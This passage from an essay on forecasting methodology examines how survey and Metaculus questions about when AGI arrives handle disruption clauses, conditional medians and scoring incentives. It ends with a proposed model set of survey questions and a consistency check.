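| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
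| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the date when the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The figure of 62.5% is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the median in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies an unconditional 40% chance by 2047.

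In its heading for this result, the Forecasting Research Institute gives 2050 as the median date without stating the condition. A reader would naturally take this to mean a 50% chance by 2050, but the two answers together imply 40%.

#### Multiplying medians

The 40% is only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of two separate sets of answers, and the panelist who gave the median answer in one set may not have given it in the other. Suppose a panel has three members, A, B and C. In both cases below, the group medians are 80% and 50%, and the only difference is that A and C have swapped their second answers.

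| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050 if before 2100, case 1 | Product | By 2050 if before 2100, case 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% in both cases, but the median panelist's unconditional forecast is 47.5% in the first and 28.5% in the second. Anyone who has the individual answers can avoid this error by multiplying each panelist's two answers first and then taking the median of the products.

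#### How the condition differs from a disruption clause

The "if" in the second part resembles a disruption clause, but panelists also estimate how likely the condition is to hold, so an analyst can use that estimate to remove the condition from the forecast. AI Impacts' respondents don't estimate how likely a disruption is.

The two conditions also affect dates differently. A forecaster who becomes more worried about war should leave a no-disruption forecast unchanged. In a two-part question, she should lower her first answer and give an *earlier* date in the second, because early arrivals are more likely to escape the war. The example curve, with 2023 as the starting year, shows how large this can be:

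| | No disruption risk | 1% yearly disruption hazard |
|---|---|---|
| AI before 2100 | 89% | 71% |
| Median, if AI comes before 2100 | 20.4 years | 16.6 years |
| Unconditional median | 24.0 years | 28.8 years |

The risk of disruption moves the conditional median almost four years earlier and the unconditional median almost five years later.

LEAP's dates already allow for disruption, so applying the conversion for no-disruption curves would count disruption twice. An analyst also cannot recover a no-disruption curve from these dates, because the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100 has several possible causes. AGI could be too difficult, a catastrophe or a ban could prevent it, the panel could disband, or its members could disagree about whether a system meets the definition. Catastrophes probably account for a minor part of the 20%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey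 of the panel, the median forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress implied a 5.6% chance of a catastrophe not caused by AI by 2100. Even if every such catastrophe came before AGI, that would be less than a third of the 20%.

Asking about the panel's opinion gives the institute an outcome it can check, but the forecast then differs slightly from one about AGI itself. The panel could agree years after the first qualifying system appears. If AGI killed everyone within a month of arriving, no panel would be left to agree that it had arrived, so a panelist who reads the question literally should count that future as a "no".

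### Which comes first

A survey team can learn what respondents think would prevent AI by asking them to divide their probability among three outcomes by a given date: AI has arrived first, a disruption has come first, or neither has happened. If disruptions are permanent, the probability given to the first outcome is already the unconditional probability of AI by that date, so no conversion is needed.

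Someone who believes in the example curve and a 1% disruption hazard would answer about 45% for AI first, 16% for disruption first and 39% for neither by a date 24 years away. With constant hazards, a 39% chance of neither event after 24 years implies a combined hazard of −ln(0.39)/24, or 3.9% a year. AI comes first in 45 of the 61 percentage points where either event happens, so its hazard is 74% of the total, or 2.9% a year. This recovers the no-disruption curve only if the dates of AI and disruption are independent, which can't be checked from the three shares.

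Few forecasters have answered a question of this kind, and each published example lacks at least one of the three parts. *AGI Predictions* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, let readers click on a scale to answer "Will we experience an existential catastrophe before we build AGI?" It defined AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so events that only slowed AI did not count.

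The combined answer from 100 forecasts was about 12%. If AGI follows the example curve, and one of the two events eventually happens, this implies a hazard of 0.39% a year and moves the median from 24 years to 25.6. The hazard is about ten times the rate implied by the tournament experts' forecasts of extinction from causes other than AI. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, because existential catastrophes include some that leave people alive, and a disaster caused by AI weaker than AGI would count as coming before AGI.

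The 12% also depends on how long respondents thought AGI would take, which the question did not specify. If they expected AGI in 50 years, the implied hazard is only 0.19%, because the risk has more time to accumulate. The question has no end date either, so the other 88% includes futures in which neither event happens, and the answer can't be used to work out when AGI will arrive.

Readers could also see other people's answers before giving their own. One commenter warned that this might influence them heavily and suggested showing the answers only afterwards. Another gave the catastrophe a 1% chance and an "AI winter" (a period of reduced funding and interest) a 70% chance of happening before AGI. The combined answer for the AI winter was 29%. AI research can recover from an AI winter, so this figure can't be used as the probability of a permanent disruption.

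Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) covers the outcome missing from the LessWrong question, in which the world reaches 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. In November 2025 the median community forecast was 5%, from 99 forecasters. The median was also 5% in October 2024, but the mean was 16.2%, so some forecasters must have given probabilities far above the median.

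If AGI and a third world war have constant, independent hazards, a 5% chance that neither happens in 24 years implies a combined hazard of about 12.5% a year. The older Metaculus forecast of a third world war by 2050 implies a hazard of about 1% a year. Subtracting this leaves 11.5% a year for AGI, which puts the median near the end of 2031. Metaculus users also gave 2031 when they forecast AGI directly in 2025, so the forecasts are fairly consistent.

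But very different beliefs could also produce the 5%. A forecaster who thinks AGI is impossible and a world war by 2050 is 95% likely should give the same answer as one who thinks a world war is impossible and AGI by 2050 is 95% likely. The question also doesn't distinguish a war before AGI from one after it.

Including all three outcomes would solve these problems, but the forecasts might not add up to 100%. According to the Metaculus guide, forecasts for a group of related questions on the site need not total 100%, even if only one outcome can happen. Survey medians may not total 100% either. A team that wants comparable probabilities for the three outcomes should make each respondent's answers total 100% and then average them, which keeps the total at 100%.

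### Conditional pairs

Metaculus also offers conditional pairs, in which users forecast one event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. For example, users could forecast whether AGI will arrive by 2047, with and without a disruption by 2047. Weighting each forecast by the probability of its assumption and adding the results gives the unconditional probability of AGI by 2047.

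For the example curve with a 1% disruption hazard, a disruption strikes within 24 years in 21.3% of futures. AI has arrived in 50% of the undisrupted futures. It has also arrived in 26.8% of the disrupted ones, because some disruptions come after it. The sum is

0.787 × 50% + 0.213 × 26.8% = 45.1%,

which matches the direct calculation. The first of the two forecasts is the survival reading of a disruption clause, with an end date that leaves no doubt about how long science must continue.

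The second forecast, which assumes a disruption, is hard to make well. Many people would forget that AI could arrive before the disruption and answer close to zero, which would lower the total to about 39%. Forecasters also have little incentive to get it right, because Metaculus annuls a conditional forecast without scoring it if its assumption turns out false. In this example, the second forecast would go unscored almost four times in five, even if every disruption left the platform running.

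### Plain questions and missing scores

The simplest way to get an unconditional forecast is to ask for the chance of AI by a certain date and leave out the disruption clause. Metaculus users have done this for years. By October 2026, about 1,900 of them had forecast the date of the first general AI system. The median was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036.

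On a platform that rewards accuracy, though, a question with no stated condition can still produce a conditional forecast. If civilisation collapses before AGI arrives, nobody will be around to declare the forecasts wrong or collect a score, so a forecaster who wants only to maximise her score can ignore those futures.

Suppose her penalty is the square of her error, and she gives AGI a probability p of arriving by some date. Let y be the chance that AGI arrives first and n the chance that neither AGI nor a collapse has happened by then. A collapse that comes first costs her nothing, so her expected penalty is

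y × (1 − p)² + n × p²,

which is smallest when p = y/(y + n). If the 1% hazard in the example curve stands for a collapse of this kind, y is 45.1% and n is 39.3% after 24 years. Her honest forecast is 45.1%, but her best forecast for the score is 53.4%. Any scoring rule that normally rewards honesty creates the same incentive.

The distortion can be larger for a question about the date of arrival. If the question stays open until AGI arrives, forecasts are scored only in futures where AGI came first. The forecaster then does best by reporting the AI-first curve, whose median is 17.8 years, even though her unconditional median is 28.8. Some date questions on Metaculus have an open upper limit, so forecasters can put probability beyond the last date shown. They can use this for futures in which AGI never comes, but the platform will reward it only if it is still running when that date passes.

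These gaps are large because they assume a 1% yearly chance of total collapse, which is high. At 0.1%, the honest forecast for year 24 is 49.5% and the forecast that scores best is 50.3%. For the date question, the honest median is 24.4 years and the median that scores best is 23.2 years. If the median were as early as November 2030, the incentive would change it by only a few weeks.

The hidden condition is also narrower than the disruption clause in a survey. A war over Taiwan could delay AGI by a decade without disrupting Metaculus, and forecasters who had ignored that risk would get worse scores.

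#### What forecasters say about the incentive

Forecasters have noticed the problem, mostly in connection with extinction. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Metaculus forecasts, quotes a Metaculus user who advised giving human extinction by 2100 the lowest possible probability. The user reasoned that the forecaster gets the maximum score if humanity survives, and that nobody will care about the result if it doesn't. The user called this a "pseudo humorous comment", but the person quoting it thought that some forecasters took such reasoning seriously.

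Another commenter replied that the incentive was far too weak to matter for 2100. By a rough estimate, Metaculus has a 6% chance of existing then, a present user has a 1% chance of being alive, and, if both happen, there is perhaps a 15% chance that the user still cares about the points. The reward would therefore be worth pursuing in about one case in ten thousand, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh it. (Someone else thought users were more likely to survive.) The same commenter conceded that the incentive might matter over shorter periods, and suggested that forecasters treat exploiting it as a breach of the community's norms.

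For AGI questions, a shorter period makes the reward matter more to forecasters but leaves less time for a collapse. If the yearly risk of a collapse is 0.1%, the chance of one by October 2036 is about 1%, so a forecaster gains very little by ignoring that risk.

People also answer when no score is possible. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) is about when the last human would die. Nobody will be left to resolve the question if the extinction happens, and the question has no answer if it doesn't. Yet 66 people forecast, with a median of 2046, and some may have thought carefully about it. Their remaining incentive is to be right or to take part in the discussion, and neither gives them a reason to ignore collapse.

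#### How Metaculus handles broken assumptions

When Metaculus cannot resolve a question in the usual way, it resolves the question as "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, or annuls it if the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question has failed. It does not score forecasts in either case, so a lesser disaster can create the same incentive as a collapse. For example, if a question relies on an annual report and a war stops the report, Metaculus may have to annul the question, and forecasters who did not consider the possibility of war lose no points.

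The platform's guidance recommends specifying in advance what happens if an assumption fails, though it acknowledges that question writers can't foresee everything. Metaculus' *Question Writing* also advises writers to consider how their criteria would work if something unexpected happened. A question about AGI could state that it resolves "no" if, for any reason, nobody has announced a qualifying system by the deadline. This restores the penalty in every future where Metaculus survives, but not in the others.

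Another approach is to ask about extinction separately. A Metaculus series about the world five years after AGI assumes that humans are not extinct, and *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers the extinction case. The Metaculus forecast was 2% in October 2025 and 1% a year later. In principle, an analyst can multiply the other forecasts by the chance that humans survive, as with a two-part question. But the extinction question has the worst incentive of all, because a forecaster can be scored only if the answer is "no".

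Rewarding people before the event can help. For distant dates, the organisers of the 2022 tournament paid participants who correctly predicted one another's forecasts. Participants receive the money whether or not civilisation lasts until 2100, but anyone who disagrees with everyone else has a reason to hide the disagreement.

Survey respondents are not scored, so scoring cannot distort their answers, but they may not think of disruption when a question does not mention it. The trial that randomises the disruption clause would help measure this. In the meantime, a survey team can mention disruption in the question and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

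### A model set of questions

The following questions are for a survey in late 2026. They combine a plain question with a four-outcome version of the which-comes-first design, because AI can still arrive after a temporary disruption.

> Someone has built high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when at least one organisation has AI systems that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for this. A disruption is a fall of more than half in the computing power used for AI research worldwide, lasting at least five years and caused by war, disease, natural disaster, economic collapse or government restrictions. A fall doesn't count if it happens only because investors or researchers lose interest, or if it begins after someone has built HLMI. (1) Allowing for everything that could speed up, delay or prevent HLMI, including disruptions,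 what is the chance that someone will have built it by the end of 2036, by the end of 2046, by the end of 2066, and at any date, however distant? Futures in which civilisation collapses and nobody ever builds HLMI count as futures without it. (2) How would you divide 100% among these descriptions of the world at the end of 2046: (a) someone has built HLMI, and no disruption began before that; (b) someone has built HLMI, but a disruption began before that; (c) nobody has built HLMI, and a disruption has begun; (d) nobody has built HLMI, and no disruption has begun? (3) Suppose that, until the end of 2046, people avert every disruption just before it would begin, and the world is otherwise as you expect it to be, including research budgets, the chip trade and relations between governments. What is the chance that someone will have built HLMI by the end of 2046?

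The first question alone gives the unconditional arrival curve. Its last part gives the probability of never arriving, which AI Impacts' respondents can't state when asked about fixed years. A respondent who disagrees with the definition of disruption can still answer the first question properly, because she has to allow for every setback, whether or not it meets the definition.

The definition matters for the other two questions. It specifies the effect on AI research, so a regional war counts if it halves the computing power in use but not if it barely affects laboratories. A long government pause can also qualify, but a loss of investor interest can't, because forecasters usually treat booms and slumps as part of AI progress. The thresholds of one half and five years are arbitrary, and others could be reasonable.

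The third question uses the removal reading and describes how the disruptions disappear. Respondents don't have to decide whether a world without war is also richer or more cooperative, because they assume that the tensions remain but war doesn't break out. The answer is comparable with the AI Impacts forecasts if respondents to those surveys also used the removal reading and had similar disruptions in mind.

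#### The consistency check

Outcomes (a) and (b) together cover every future with HLMI by 2046, so their sum should equal the second answer to question 1. If the two differ, an online form can show both figures and add:

> These two numbers describe the same thing, so they should be equal. Please look at both answers again and change whichever seems wrong to you.

Respondents should be free to change either answer. A commenter on *AGI Predictions* noticed that four of its questions were linked in a similar way. Their intuitive answer to the last was 41%, but their answers to the other three implied 47.6%, and they decided to enter the calculated figure. Someone replied that the order of the questions was accidental and so was no reason to trust the first three answers more than the fourth. It would be better to reconsider all four until they were both consistent and believable. The survey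 team should also keep the original answers, since the size of the mismatch shows how carefully people were thinking.

The answer to question 3 must also lie between the probability of (a) and 100% minus the probability of (d). In (a), no disruption begins before HLMI arrives, and in (d), none begins before the end of 2046, so averting disruptions changes nothing in either future. HLMI still exists in all of (a) and in none of (d), but it might or might not exist in (b) and (c).

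Suppose a respondent believes in the example curve, a 1% disruption hazard and a single halt of five years. For a date 20 years away, her answers would be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1, for 2046 | 42% |
| 2 (a) | 40% |
| 2 (b) | 2% |
| 2 (c) | 12% |
| 2 (d) | 46% |
| 3 | 44% |

The two HLMI outcomes add up to 42%, as they should, and 44% lies within the permitted range of 40% to 54%. Disruption lowers her forecast for 2046 by two percentage points. An analyst can get this difference from answers 1 and 3 without assuming that the dates are independent or that disruptions are permanent.

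#### What the set costs

A respondent has to read about 260 words and give nine numbers, compared with three for the HLMI question in the AI Impacts surveys. That might take five minutes, a third of a 15-minute questionnaire, and some people would give up.

The extra questions are also hard to answer. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people to produce 75 forecasting questions about AI risk, but had only eight forecasters for most of them. They describe the forecasting as unusually difficult because it involved low probabilities, distant dates and conditional forecasts, some of them made very quickly. They expect one or two questions per interview would usually be more efficient. Outcome (b) in the model set would be similarly hard to forecast, since few people have a considered view on whether its probability is 2% or 6%.

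A survey team can reduce the burden on respondents by asking everyone question 1 and only a random quarter the other two. With as many HLMI respondents as in 2023, that quarter would contain about 430 people. If their answers varied as much as those in 2023, the average for question 3 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether researchers expect disruption to change the forecast by ten points or more, but not to detect the effect of rare catastrophes.

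Only the first two questions would work on a forecasting platform, because nobody can observe the world described in the third. Even the second would need someone to estimate how much computing power AI research uses worldwide. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, although it makes exceptions for important ones.
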